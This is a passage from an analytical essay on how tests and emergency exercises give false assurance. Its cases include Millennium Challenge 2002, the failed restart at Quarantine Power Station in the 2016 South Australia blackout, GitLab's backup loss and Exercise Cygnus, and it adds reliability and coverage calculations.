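General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, gave the official side at a Pentagon briefing (U.S. Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). He said Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. The command had transport aircraft for only 36 hours and about 17 days for the whole event. In a real war it would have waited for a chemical attack to clear, but here it had no time to wait, so it did not allow one. Kernan regretted promising "free play" and flatly denied that anyone had decided the result in advance.

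He also thought the simulation had exaggerated the naval disaster. The live ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the computer moved the simulated fleet there too, although the Navy would normally fight from beyond the horizon. Staff had also switched off the ships' simulated defenses, which had been shooting at civilian aircraft and shipping.

Van Riper's report answers part of this. Blue's simulated missiles could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, so the Navy officer recalculated the losses without the hits from those missiles. That restored only one ship, a cruiser. But the recalculation doesn't correct for the fleet's position near the shore, so the sinking is weak evidence about how a real fleet would have fared, and the control group had good reason to refloat the ships.

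Kernan's defense is weaker for the later scripting. A shortage of aircraft explains why paratroopers had to jump on a certain day, but not why their landing should count as evidence that Blue could have overcome the air defenses. The controllers could have let the troops jump for practice and recorded separately that the simulated attack on those defenses had failed. The command later seems to have conceded much of this in its postmortem. *Millennium Challenge 2002*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, quotes the command as admitting there that "the end state was scripted" and that the scripting ensured a Blue victory.

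Even so, Blue's victory did not get all the new ideas approved. Kernan said that only two of the four main ones were ready to go forward and that the other two, "effects-based operations" and "operational net assessment," needed more work. Van Riper had seen no benefit from either. Outside advisers also found the claims for them unpersuasive. Their report, the Defense Science Board's *Phase I Report of the DSB Task Force on Joint Experimentation* (2003), criticized the command's presentation for mixing what had happened with opinions about it.

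### Coaching that builds skill

Guards at a nuclear weapons plant need notice of a mock attack because they carry real weapons and might otherwise shoot someone playing an attacker.

A restarted war game can also train people well. If the Blue officers had gone home after losing their fleet, they would have learned only one lesson and missed two weeks of practice. The Defense Science Board found that both Army corps involved had benefited, and that participants and trainers had changed how they worked. Van Riper himself accepted that the command could present the event as a training exercise.

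Preparing for a test can also build real skill. The Wackenhut employees accused of leaking told the inspectors that the company focused its training on the most vulnerable parts of the site, as did the tests. They said someone who didn't know this might mistake good preparation for a leak. The training they described makes sense, since real attackers would probably look for weak points too. But the guards could not have learned from it how many attackers to expect or where the diversion would be, and some witnesses said they had known both.

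Preparation improves the capability if it would still help after the examiner changed the building, the date or the people on shift. Practice in retaking a building from attackers would still help, but knowing which wall tonight's attack will come through would not, and taping over a sensor improves only the score. Learning one scenario thoroughly, as in LILCO's repeated roadblock drills, falls somewhere between because it helps if the real emergency is similar. An examiner can test for general skill by adding a variation that nobody has seen. A team with that skill should do slightly worse, while a team that has memorized the answers should do much worse.

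Examiners can also prevent some kinds of gaming in announced exercises. After Wackenhut's managers learned that stand-by guards had been joining the tests, they introduced a "snapshot", in which they note where every guard is at a given moment and start the exercise from those positions. The guards can still have a safety warning, but managers can't add six or seven extra people. The snapshot doesn't prevent scenarios from leaking. To address leaks, the DOE Office of Inspector General asked the site's managers to reconsider whether a company should help plan a test that its own guards take.

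## The view that honest tests check the wrong thing

An organization can test honestly and still get a false pass if the test leaves out the step that will fail in an emergency. No one has to leak the scenario, swap in the best guards or refloat the ships. Engineers can run such a test carefully and report the results truthfully every year without finding the fault.

Secrecy and outside examiners should expose cheating, but they should make little difference if the test checks the wrong thing and the examiners follow the same procedure. The failure should also surprise the people involved, and anyone who compares the test with the real emergency procedure should be able to see what the test left out. The September 2016 blackout in South Australia closely fits this description.

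### The blackout and the failed restart

On the afternoon of September 28, 2016, two tornadoes about 170 kilometers apart damaged three of South Australia's high-voltage lines, causing six dips in voltage within about two minutes. According to *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the final report of the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), nine wind farms then cut their output by 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds. The flow of power from neighboring Victoria over the Heywood Interconnector surged until a protection scheme disconnected the link. The generators still running in South Australia could not carry the load alone, and at 4:18 p.m., eastern Australian time, some 850,000 customers lost power. *Mechanisms to enhance resilience in the power system* (2019), a review by the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the market's rules, cites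 an estimate from a business group's survey that the blackout cost A$367 million.

AEMO found that the wind farms' turbines rode through individual voltage dips, but a setting at eight of the nine farms allowed only a certain number of dips within two minutes. A test with a single dip could not have revealed that limit.

AEMO had contracts with two power stations in the state for restart services. At Origin Energy's Quarantine Power Station, one unit, QPS1, was to start and power the pumps, fans and other auxiliary equipment of another, QPS5. QPS5 would then deliver 120 megawatts to the grid, enough to help other power stations start. ElectraNet, the company that runs the state's transmission lines, would do the switching.

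The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) investigated the failure and later asked for new rules on restart services. Its request, *SRAS Procedures* (2019), gives the sequence. AEMO activated the agreement with Origin at 4:32 p.m. and asked for QPS1 at 4:37. At 4:46 ElectraNet closed the last circuit breaker between QPS1 and QPS5, but it tripped open. ElectraNet tried five times to close it again. The breaker's mechanism ran out of stored energy on the third attempt, and after that it had to be closed by hand at the site. By then power was becoming available from Victoria and the weather was bad, so no crew went until 11 a.m. the next day, and Origin never delivered the 120 megawatts.

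Origin had tested the same service on May 21, about four months earlier, and QPS5 had started. Its tests had used much the same switching steps since 2009, when AEMO's predecessor first contracted the unit, but the real restart used a different order.

| | Annual test | Restart on September 28, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Close the breakers between QPS1 and QPS5, then start QPS1 gradually | Start QPS1, then close the last breaker to QPS5 |
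| Effect on QPS5's equipment | Current rises gradually (a "soft start") | Full voltage arrives at once (a "hard start") |
| Company that wrote the switching steps | ElectraNet, at Origin's request | ElectraNet, from AEMO's outline of restoration options |
| Result | QPS5 started | The breaker tripped and QPS5 stayed off |

The order matters because of the transformers between a generator and the equipment it feeds. A transformer passes power from one winding of wire to another through an iron core, which the alternating voltage magnetizes in one direction and then the other. When full voltage reaches a transformer suddenly, the magnetism in the core can climb to about twice its usual peak, or higher if some was left over from the last time it ran. The iron can't hold that much, so it saturates. The winding then no longer limits the current well, and the transformer may briefly draw several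 times its normal current, a surge engineers call inrush current. If the voltage rises slowly from zero, the core never saturates and there is hardly any surge.

Inrush does no harm if it passes quickly, but it can look like a short circuit. A protective relay measures the current and signals a breaker to open when the current is too high for too long. Its settings are a compromise between reacting fast to a real short circuit and ignoring the harmless surge of a normal start. According to the AER, Quarantine's settings had been in place since 2009 and were incompatible with the hard start. They had never caused trouble in a test because the soft start did not produce a surge that would trigger the relays.

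### Why nobody compared the two sequences

ElectraNet wrote both sets of switching steps, so it was the only company that knew they differed. The AER found that ElectraNet hadn't realized the difference was important. ElectraNet did not think it was responsible for working out how the real restart sequence would affect Quarantine. It expected AEMO to pass the sequence to Origin, since those two had the contract, and assumed that Origin would check it.

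AEMO considered the transmission companies the experts on switching. It did not review ElectraNet's restart sequence in detail or approve it, although ElectraNet believed it was sending AEMO these documents for that purpose. After each test, AEMO did receive Origin's engineering report, which described the soft start. Origin did not know about the hard start, so it could not object to it. Each of the three companies had a reasonable explanation for why it thought another was checking.

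AEMO's 2014 guideline might have prevented this. It required the transmission company, where applicable, to endorse the test procedure before AEMO approved it. ElectraNet thought its role was only to write switching steps for the test, not to endorse the procedure. The AER thought the guideline was clear and ElectraNet had read it too narrowly. But endorsing the procedure would have helped only if somebody at ElectraNet had also thought about the real restart while reading it.

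None of this looks like cheating. Although Origin had a commercial reason to want a pass, since AEMO was paying it for the service, and a soft start is easier on the equipment, it didn't know that the real procedure required anything harder, so it can't have chosen the soft start to avoid it. ElectraNet knew that the test differed from the real procedure, but it gained nothing from Origin's passing. In a fact sheet on its investigation, the AER reported no specific breach of the rules in the restoration, although it found breaches of five clauses before the blackout and while the electricity market was suspended afterward.

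Quarantine's restart plan was also not a fantasy document in Clarke's sense, because engineers understand how to start one gas turbine from another and had done it at this station in May. AEMO and the AER explain the failure at different levels. AEMO attributes it to the switching sequence, and the AER attributes it mainly to confusion over roles and over who should pass on or check information. The two accounts are compatible, because clearer roles would have helped only if they had led someone to compare the two sequences.

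### How much the failure cost

Mintaro, the second restart provider, also had trouble when its emergency diesel generator tripped soon after starting. AEMO says this did not delay the restoration, because the diesel could not by itself have restarted the large generating units around Torrens Island, near Adelaide. AEMO also told the regulator that it had not called on Mintaro that day and would not have done so. If that is right, the state had less in reserve than its two contracts suggested, because Mintaro could not simply take over if Quarantine failed.

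The restart succeeded because of the connection to Victoria, which the tornadoes had not damaged. AEMO's restart plan used supply from both Victoria and Quarantine, and the first customers had power again by 7 p.m. By midnight, AEMO and the network companies had restored 80 to 90% of the load that could be restored. AEMO considers this in line with restoration after other recent blackouts in Australia and abroad. The AER calculates that the state's generators were cleared to restart one hour later than they would have been if Quarantine had not failed.

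So this false pass did modest direct damage, and it did not cause the blackout or account for most of the A$367 million. The risk was larger, because if a tornado had brought down the line to Victoria, South Australia would have had to restart from inside the state, with Quarantine cut off by an open breaker and Mintaro's diesel stopped.

### What repeated passes can prove

A run of successful tests is evidence of something, and statisticians can say how much. Let *p* be the chance that a restart attempt fails. If the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper limit for *p* with 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5% and solve:

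(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If Origin took a test every year from 2009 through 2016 and passed them all, it passed eight in a row. A service that failed more than about 31% of the time would do that less than once in 20 tries, so eight passes are fair evidence that the failure rate is below 31%. They don't rule out a rate of 20 or 25%, which is much too high for a service the state may need only once in a decade. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5% would take 59 passes in a row, or 59 years of annual tests.

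That guarantee is already weak, and at Quarantine it applied only to the soft start. No number of soft starts can establish a limit on how often a hard start will fail, because each one misses the same fault.

People find this hard to grasp intuitively. Eight good results over several years look like a track record, and an engineer who proposed changing a procedure that had always worked would have had to justify the change. It didn't help that the last test was recent, because the relay settings were as wrong for a hard start on the day of that test in May as they were in September.

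### Test coverage

Reliability engineers have a standard way to estimate the risk that remains after an incomplete test. They use it for safety equipment that sits idle until an emergency, such as a valve that should close when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. A fault in such a valve stays hidden until somebody tests the valve or needs it. Engineers estimate how likely the valve is to have a hidden fault when the emergency comes, which they call the average probability of failure on demand.

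Let λ be the rate at which hidden faults appear, *C* the coverage of the regular test, *T* the time between tests, and *R* the time between complete renewals, when engineers overhaul or replace everything. Then, as long as faults are rare,

average probability of failure on demand = λ × [*C* × *T*/2 + (1 − *C*) × *R*/2]

A fault that the regular test can reveal is as likely to appear just after a test as just before one, so on average it stays hidden for half the test interval. Other faults stay hidden for half the renewal interval on average, because nobody looks at the parts where they occur until renewal.

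Suppose a restart unit develops 0.02 hidden faults a year, or one every 50 years, and its owner tests it yearly and renews it completely after 20 years. If the test can reveal every fault, the probability of failure is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. If the test can reveal only 80% of faults, the probability is 0.02 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 10), or 4.8%, which is almost five times as high.

Testing more often does little about this:

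| Coverage | Yearly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 4.8% | 4.1% |

With 80% coverage, testing monthly instead of yearly lowers the probability of failure only from 4.8% to 4.1%. Keeping the yearly test but raising its coverage to 95% lowers it to 2.0%. A complete renewal every five years instead of every 20 would lower it to 1.8%. A manager who has money for more testing should therefore usually spend it on testing something the current test doesn't cover.

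However, the formula understates the risk of failure in a case like Quarantine because it assumes that equipment starts out sound and develops faults over time. The conflict between Quarantine's relay settings and a hard start existed as soon as a hard start became part of the restart plan, and it would have remained through any number of soft-start tests. To allow for such faults, the engineer has to add the share of units with a built-in fault that their tests cannot reveal. If that share were one in 20, it would add about five percentage points to every figure in the table, however often anyone tested the units.

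Coverage is also hard to determine. Any figure, such as 80%, rests on a list of possible faults like the one Jackson and McKay recommend. Faults that nobody has thought of are missing from the list and probably also from the test, so the figure will tend to be too high.

### GitLab's backups

Computer backups raise the same problem, because it is easy to check that a backup job has run but harder to restore a whole system from the copy. GitLab, a company that stores and manages software projects for other developers, described one case in unusual detail in *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017). On January 31, 2017, a GitLab engineer who was trying to repair a standby database accidentally deleted a directory on the main database server. He stopped within a second or two, but about 300 gigabytes had already been lost. GitLab then turned to its backups.

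GitLab had set up a program to copy its database to Amazon's cloud storage every day, but the storage folder was empty. The program's version was older than the database's, and it had been stopping with an error. It sent warnings by email, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the right authentication. GitLab used Microsoft's disk snapshots for its file servers but had not switched them on for the database servers. The standby database had fallen behind, and engineers had already wiped it to rebuild it.

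The only remaining copy was a snapshot that an engineer had happened to take about six hours earlier to load fresh data into a test environment. GitLab restored the site from that copy and lost roughly six hours of changes, which affected about 5,000 projects and 700 new user accounts.

GitLab fits this view less closely than Quarantine does, because its engineers had no regular restore test, rather than one that checked the wrong thing. According to the postmortem, this was because nobody was responsible for testing restores. The engineers relied instead on the absence of warnings, which could have meant either that the backups were working or that the warnings were not getting through. The copy that worked was a snapshot of a kind they regularly loaded into a running database as part of their ordinary work, so they had in effect been testing that method from end to end.

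### Restarts in other countries

Black starts of whole regions are rare. The AER counted two major supply disruptions in the first 20 years of Australia's national electricity market, so evidence also has to come from other countries.

In February 2021 a long freeze brought Texas within minutes of a total blackout. Operators saved the grid by cutting power to millions of customers, so nobody had to attempt a black start, which might have gone badly. A joint inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, found that more than half of the state's black-start units had an outage, lost output or failed to start at some point during the freeze. The inquiry traced most of the generator failures that week to frozen equipment and fuel problems. A start test on a mild day with plenty of gas in the pipeline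 doesn't check for either problem.

The freeze also undermines the usual argument for having several units. If two units each fail 5% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in 400 attempts. But a cold snap can stop both on the same morning. Testing them separately in good weather would give each a clean record without revealing that they could fail together.

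Almost all of Chile lost power on February 25, 2025. Officials blamed part of the slow recovery on the remote-control system of Transelec, the country's largest transmission company. A test that ends when a generator is running doesn't check whether control room staff can see and operate the substations the generator is supposed to feed, and if they can't, it is of limited use.

Two months later, on April 28, a blackout in Spain and Portugal affected more than 50 million customers, according to AEMO (2025). This time the restart largely worked. Portugal had no outside supply at first, and its grid operator rebuilt the network from two black-start stations, the hydroelectric plant at Castelo de Bode and the gas plant at Tapada do Outeiro. Spain used its connections to France and Morocco and its own hydroelectric stations. Most customers in both countries had power again by the next morning.

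We can't tell from these cases how often a tested restart unit fails, because people choose which cases to write about, and investigators spend much more time on failures than on successful starts. Estimating the failure rate would require a record of every contracted unit that a grid operator called on after a blackout, with its test history. But the failures in these cases often involved things that a routine start test would not cover: the order of switching, the weather, the fuel and the control room.

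### Could anyone have seen the gap beforehand?

Every test differs from a real emergency in many ways, most of which don't matter. The May test at Quarantine took place on a different day, in different weather, with different people on shift. After a failure, an investigator can always find a difference and say the organization tested the wrong thing. That explanation is just hindsight unless someone can identify the important differences in advance.

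The problem at Quarantine could have been noticed before the blackout. One company had already written both sequences, and they put the same steps in a different order. A relay engineer who compared the two would have had good reason to ask about inrush. The AER accepted that a unit needing a soft start may be uncommon, which makes ElectraNet's oversight easier to forgive, but it also concluded that ElectraNet had been in a unique position to notice the discrepancy and raise it. The frozen generators in Texas were even easier to foresee, since a freeze in 2011 had also caused blackouts there.

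Anyone who opened GitLab's folder would have seen that it was empty. The gaps in these examples were easy to find, but people missed them because they saw a reassuring sign, such as a successful start or a quiet inbox, and didn't think to check further.

Though narrow, the soft starts were good tests of a turbine, and the mistake was treating them as tests of the restart. Each one showed that QPS1 would run, that QPS5's auxiliary equipment worked and that QPS5 could generate. The test would probably have caught a cracked blade or a dead battery in QPS5. Origin also had to disconnect the unit from the network to imitate a blackout, and extending the test further along the grid would have meant taking lines out of service that customers were using.

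Calling a test "honest" can also be too generous. People who design a test for their own equipment tend to choose conditions in which it runs well, and they can do so without meaning to deceive anyone. If they then learn that the real conditions are harsher and keep the old test, they are gaming it. By the AER's account, Origin did not know this about its test at Quarantine.

### Changes to Australian restart tests

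AEMO acted quickly on the particular fault. According to AEMO, those responsible had implemented and tested a fix for Quarantine's switching problem by March 2017. The AER adds that the unusual arrangement at QPS5 no longer exists.

AEMO also rewrote its guideline in 2017. Test procedures must now copy the procedure for a real blackout. Where they differ, the provider must list and explain the differences and supply evidence that the extra steps will work. The transmission company must also approve the test procedure. AEMO stated in its *AER investigation report into South Australia's 2016 state-wide blackout* (2018) that it had carried out all 19 actions it set itself after the blackout.

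This guideline would probably have exposed the hard start if it had been in force in 2016. It might not have, because ElectraNet already knew that the sequences differed, and someone who understood the relays would still have had to recognize which of the listed differences mattered. The requirement for evidence that the extra steps work is stronger, because it obliges the provider to try a hard start or at least calculate the current.

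The AER pointed out in 2019 that the guideline was not binding. Power stations had a commercial reason to follow it, but transmission companies were not parties to the restart contracts. ElectraNet had also misread the previous guideline. The AER therefore asked for rules requiring a comparison between test and real procedures, obliging network companies to help with testing, and putting communication arrangements in writing. It expected the comparison to cost little or nothing extra. In 2020 the AEMC changed the rules on restart services, drawing on proposals from the AER and AEMO, and provided for physical tests of restart paths.

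A comparison on paper can only show differences between documents. It won't reveal a relay whose actual setting differs from the one on file, or a line that behaves differently from the model when a single generator energizes it. Finding those problems requires sending power down the path.

The industry has moved in that direction, though not steadily. In September 2025 the AEMC Reliability Panel (2025), which sets the standard for restart services, published a draft that found no clear need to change the regulatory framework, but it asked others in the industry for their views. In October AEMO and the electricity network company AusNet proposed a wider testing program, with compulsory "deep network testing" in certain situations. This tests a restart pathway, the planned sequence of generators and network equipment that would bring the grid back. AusNet reports that the Panel adopted the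 proposals in full in December. AusNet helped write them and has an interest in presenting them as a success, but the Panel did change its position after the September draft.

Deep network tests would cover far more of what failed in 2016. A test that ran the real sequence at Quarantine would have tripped the breaker on a quiet day with a crew nearby. These tests still fall well short of reproducing a blackout. They follow one path, on a date when operators have enough spare capacity to take the lines out of service, and the rest of the grid remains available if something goes wrong. Rehearsing with the whole system down would cover more, but the risk to customers has to be weighed separately.

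Wind farms, solar panels and batteries are replacing the large spinning generators that older restart plans were built around, and AEMO has been studying how to restart a system with the future mix. A restart path that passes in 2026 may depend on a gas turbine that closes in 2030. The next plan will then need its own tests, because the old passes will provide very little evidence that it works.

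## The view that exercises reveal faults which organizations then leave unrepaired

At Quarantine, nobody recognized the fault until the restart failed. Emergency managers, however, often describe cases in which an exercise exposed a weakness and somebody wrote it down, but the organization still had it when the disaster came. In their account, a better test would not have helped, because the weakness was already known and nobody had the money, the responsibility or the time to repair it.

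Such an exercise can come to serve as a false pass even though its honest result was a failure. Officials who know that the exercise took place, that a report exists and that a committee has taken it up may conclude that the organization is ready when it has changed almost nothing.

A case supports this view only if the finding was recorded before the disaster and a repair would have made a difference. The well-known cases meet the first condition better than the second.

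### Hurricane Pam and the unfinished plan

In July 2004, FEMA and Louisiana's emergency managers brought about 300 officials to Baton Rouge for five days to plan for an imaginary hurricane called Pam. In the scenario, the storm sent water over the levees and flooded New Orleans. The planners knew that roughly 100,000 residents had no car, and their contractor's model predicted more than 60,000 deaths.

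The officials drafted parts of a response plan and left other parts, including transport, for later workshops. A Senate committee that investigated the response to Hurricane Katrina reported in 2006 that FEMA had put off follow-up workshops because it couldn't find about $15,000 for travel. Katrina struck in August 2005 and killed more than 1,300 people. Tens of thousands waited days for buses at the Superdome and the convention center.

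An agency of FEMA's size could afford $15,000, but someone with a budget ranked the workshops below other things. More workshops might have brought the buses sooner, though no transport plan could have prevented the collapse of several floodwalls that flooded the city.

Louisiana did fix another problem in the same year. Enormous traffic jams formed when people fled Hurricane Ivan in September 2004, and the state redesigned its plan for running both sides of the highways outbound. More than a million people got out before Katrina. The state could evidently repair a serious fault in under a year, at least one that had angered thousands of drivers.

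### Exercise Cygnus and the board that stopped meeting

The British government held Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from government departments, the health services, eight local planning groups and six prisons. They worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis center, set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

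Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) judged the country's command structures to be sound but its plans, policies and capability "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. One of its 22 detailed lessons was that hospitals, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand fast enough. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would have needed a great deal of support to take them.

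The director who introduced the report only "suggested" that "the appropriate organisations" review the lessons and decide whether to do anything more. Public Health England assigned the lesson on staff absence to "All organisations", so no particular one was responsible for acting on it.

According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), a ministerial committee discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017, which the prime minister called the greatest risk the country faced, but nobody mentioned the main conclusion of Exercise Cygnus. The committee never met again after asking for a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which was supposed to finish its work by early 2018. The board's work plan left out several things the ministers had agreed to consider, such as keeping non-essential workers at home.

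By August 2017 a senior official was warning of "a lack of resource committed to the programme". The board held no meetings between November 2018 and November 2019. Much of the staff time had gone to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. After November 2019 the board didn't meet again until January 23, 2020, when the new coronavirus was already spreading in China.

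Yellowhammer explains only part of the delay. The board had already missed its deadline, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that it would have finished late even without Yellowhammer. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, said the Brexit preparations had also made the country "match fit" for the pandemic, because the government had recruited about 15,000 people it could move to other work and built up stocks of critical medicines.

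Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, testified that the board had reassured him because it was "a resourced structure to make it happen". So the exercise, which had found the country unprepared, contributed to his belief that it was prepared.

When the government checked its progress in June 2020, it had fully addressed eight of the 22 lessons and partly addressed six, and was still working on the other eight, according to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Officials had finished a draft bill and some work on managing excess deaths, but not the plans for expanding health and social care. Wales had found the same weakness in social care during its own part of Cygnus in 2014, two years before the national exercise.

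The UK Covid-19 Inquiry believes the country would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on the lessons of all its past exercises. Acting on Cygnus alone would have helped less. Cygnus began in week seven of its scenario, so the players never tried to stop the virus from spreading, and no British exercise before Covid-19 rehearsed mass testing or a lockdown. To that extent Cygnus, like the soft starts at Quarantine, tested the wrong thing. Completing all 22 of its lessons might have helped hospitals and care homes but would probably not have produced a national testing system.

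Exercise Alice, held in February 2016, came closer because it rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a severe disease caused by another coronavirus. In the scenario, the outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. The players asked how South Korea had handled MERS the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation.

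The Department of Health was responsible for assigning these actions but didn't, and it never produced the briefing paper or the quarantine plan. A shortage of money explains very little, since an official could have written the paper in a few days if the department had made it someone's job. Outsiders didn't know the work was missing, so they couldn't complain. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, first heard of Exercise Alice in autumn 2022.

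### Winchester Accord and the Manchester Arena

On May 22, 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at an Ariana Grande concert at Manchester Arena. A year earlier, in an exercise called Winchester Accord, the city's emergency services had rehearsed their response to a suicide bombing at the Trafford Centre shopping mall. According to The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry*, a lawyer for bereaved families told the public inquiry that emergency services had not fixed the problems the exercise exposed. Firefighters arrived 90 minutes late in the exercise and two hours late at the real attack.

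*A Litany of Failure*, a commentary in a trade magazine, describes a second warning. The police duty officer, who has to run the first stage of the response, was overwhelmed during the exercise, but the police discounted this. The commentary also faults the police for leaving out the fire service, a criticism they dispute.

Many of the same problems occurred on the night of the bombing. Only one paramedic entered the scene in the first 40 minutes, according to IQ Magazine's *Manchester attack report slams emergency response*, and the police took more than two hours to declare a major incident. The trade site IFSEC Global reports that commanders from the different services did not gather in one place or communicate effectively. In its *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*, the Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service calls its response "wholly inadequate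 and totally ineffective".

The fire service was late both times, but not necessarily for the same reason. Exercises contain artificial delays, such as crews waiting for a controller's signal, and a duty officer may have less help than on a normal shift. These conditions make it easy to explain away a failure, just as hints from controllers make it easy to overrate a success. The police could have settled the question by rerunning that hour with a normally staffed control room.

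Money is not a very convincing excuse here. A year may be too short to rebuild a control room, but it is long enough to assign the duty officer an assistant and make one person responsible for calling the fire service. The harder problem was probably that the fault lay between organizations, so each could regard it as somebody else's.

Sir John Saunders, who chaired the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), wrote in its second volume that services must make changes when an exercise goes wrong, a passage quoted in the Emergency Planning College's *UK Resilience Lessons Digest*. He later held public hearings on whether organizations were carrying out his recommendations, as Counter Terrorism Policing's *Manchester Arena Inquiry Monitored Recommendation hearings* describes. By its own account, Greater Manchester Police has since reformed its control room and improved how it debriefs critical incidents.

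### Sioux City and South Korea

On July 19, 1989, United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, lost all hydraulic power over Iowa when its tail engine broke apart. The crew steered with the two remaining engines and crash-landed at Sioux City about 45 minutes later. The aircraft broke up and burned, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

Local emergency services had held a full-scale exercise in 1987, which Alfred Haynes, the captain of Flight 232, described in talks he gave after the accident. The planners had imagined a wide-body jet, of a type that didn't normally serve Sioux City, crashing on a closed runway with 150 survivors. Flight 232 was a wide-body jet that crashed on a closed runway, and slightly more than 150 people survived.

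The runway is the most striking coincidence but perhaps the least important, because rescuers treat burns the same way wherever the aircraft stops. The number of survivors probably mattered more, since 150 badly injured people are too many for a small city's usual ambulances and emergency rooms. To prepare for that many, planners have to arrange help from neighboring towns and decide beforehand which patients go to which hospital. An exercise with 15 survivors on the same runway would have looked just as realistic but raised none of these problems.

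Sioux City was also lucky. Rescuers had more than half an hour's warning, in daylight. The hospitals were changing shifts, so two sets of staff were available, and 285 members of the Air National Guard were on duty at the airport. Nobody can say how many survivors owed their lives to the exercise rather than to these circumstances.

The exercise had not revealed every fault. During the fire, a water truck stopped pumping because a part inside one of its hoses had shifted and blocked the flow. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, recommended regular tests of fire trucks at full discharge. People had rehearsed their roles with some realism, but the rehearsal could not show whether a pump would keep running at its limit.

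Sioux City is good evidence that rehearsal helps, but weaker evidence that fixing the faults found in exercises helps, since the practice alone could have made the difference. It would fully support the emergency managers' case only if the 1987 exercise had exposed faults that somebody fixed before 1989.

South Korea is a clearer example of repair. After the MERS outbreak in 2015, it added hospital isolation beds, rooms with ventilators and dialysis, and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, it could detect Covid-19 cases and respond quickly in January 2020. Taiwan had made similar use of its experience with SARS.

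Both governments, however, had learned from real outbreaks rather than exercises, just as Louisiana fixed its evacuation routes after a real traffic jam. These few cases suggest that a real failure creates pressure for repairs that an exercise report does not. Citizens who have stood in line for a test or sat in a car for ten hours will ask what the government has done about it, whereas hardly anyone outside the British government knew enough about Exercise Alice to ask.

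### What research on exercises measures

Studies of exercises seldom check whether organizations repair the faults that exercises reveal. In 2017, Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed research on health emergency exercises and found that most studies measured participants' knowledge or confidence, while few measured how people or organizations performed later.

A questionnaire on the last afternoon of an exercise can't show whether anybody will buy the missing ventilators. It can measure knowledge, which is worth doing, and confidence, which can help someone act quickly. But increased confidence may also be a warning sign, because if nothing else changes, the organization is more likely to rely on a fallback that doesn't work.

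OSRL, an oil spill response company, also complains that there is little good evidence about what makes an exercise effective. This is an industry opinion, not a systematic review, but such evidence is hard to get. Disasters are rare, and organizations that exercise a lot may also be richer or better managed, so a researcher who found that they did better in a flood couldn't easily credit the exercises. Another complication is that some organizations regard learning as a result and others as a continuing process, according to a study summarized in PreventionWeb's *Learning from disaster events and exercises in civil protection organizations*. Organizations that regard it as a result may consider a lesson learned once the report is finished.

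Researchers could avoid waiting for a disaster by counting repairs. If every fault counts equally, the share of an organization's faults that an exercise removes is

share removed = *C* × *r*

where *C* is the coverage of the exercise and *r* is the share of its findings that the organization repairs. Suppose an exercise can reveal 80% of the faults, and the organization repairs eight findings out of 22, as the British government had fully done with the lessons of Cygnus by June 2020. The exercise then removes 0.8 × 8/22, or about 29% of the faults. Raising its coverage to 95% would increase this only to 35%. Repairing every finding, with no improvement in the exercise, would increase it to 80%.

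That partly reverses the advice for an organization like Origin, which passed its tests and had no list of known faults. A manager with a long list of unrepaired faults should usually fund repairs before a more realistic exercise.

### When neglect becomes a symbol

A follower of Clarke could accept all this and still call the exercises symbolic. An organization that holds exercises year after year and never acts on the findings may be running the exercises for some other purpose. Birkland made a similar argument about lessons-learned reports after disasters. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry came close to the same view when it concluded that exercises and reports had become "an end in themselves". Testing, tracing, isolation and border controls came up repeatedly in British exercises between 2003 and 2016, so someone planning another exercise could have guessed both what it would find and that nobody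 would act on it.

On this argument, "we had no money" is not really a rival explanation, because even if a junior official has to take the shortage as given, someone higher up decided not to provide the money. FEMA's $15,000 is an obvious example.

Cygnus fits Clarke's theory badly in one respect, though. His fantasy documents reassure outsiders, but Cygnus led to the embarrassing conclusion that the country was unprepared. The government kept that conclusion largely to itself, so it couldn't reassure the public. The Local Government Association obtained the report only after another organization went to court in 2020. Hancock's testimony suggests that ministers may still have been reassured, but if so, it was by the board rather than the exercise.

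Investigators could test the two explanations against each other if organizations kept proper records. For each finding, these would give the date, the person responsible, the estimated cost, every decision to delay, and the evidence used to declare the fault fixed.

| In the record | If money, ownership or time was lacking | If the exercise was symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Someone worked out the cost and asked for the money | Nobody worked out what a repair would cost |
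| Findings closed first | Cheap and easy ones, whether they need a document or a practical change | Ones that need only a document, even when a practical change would be cheap |
| After another emergency interrupts | Work resumes when staff return | Work stays stopped until the next exercise or inquiry |
| Proof of repair | Another test of the same fault | A new plan, committee or training course |

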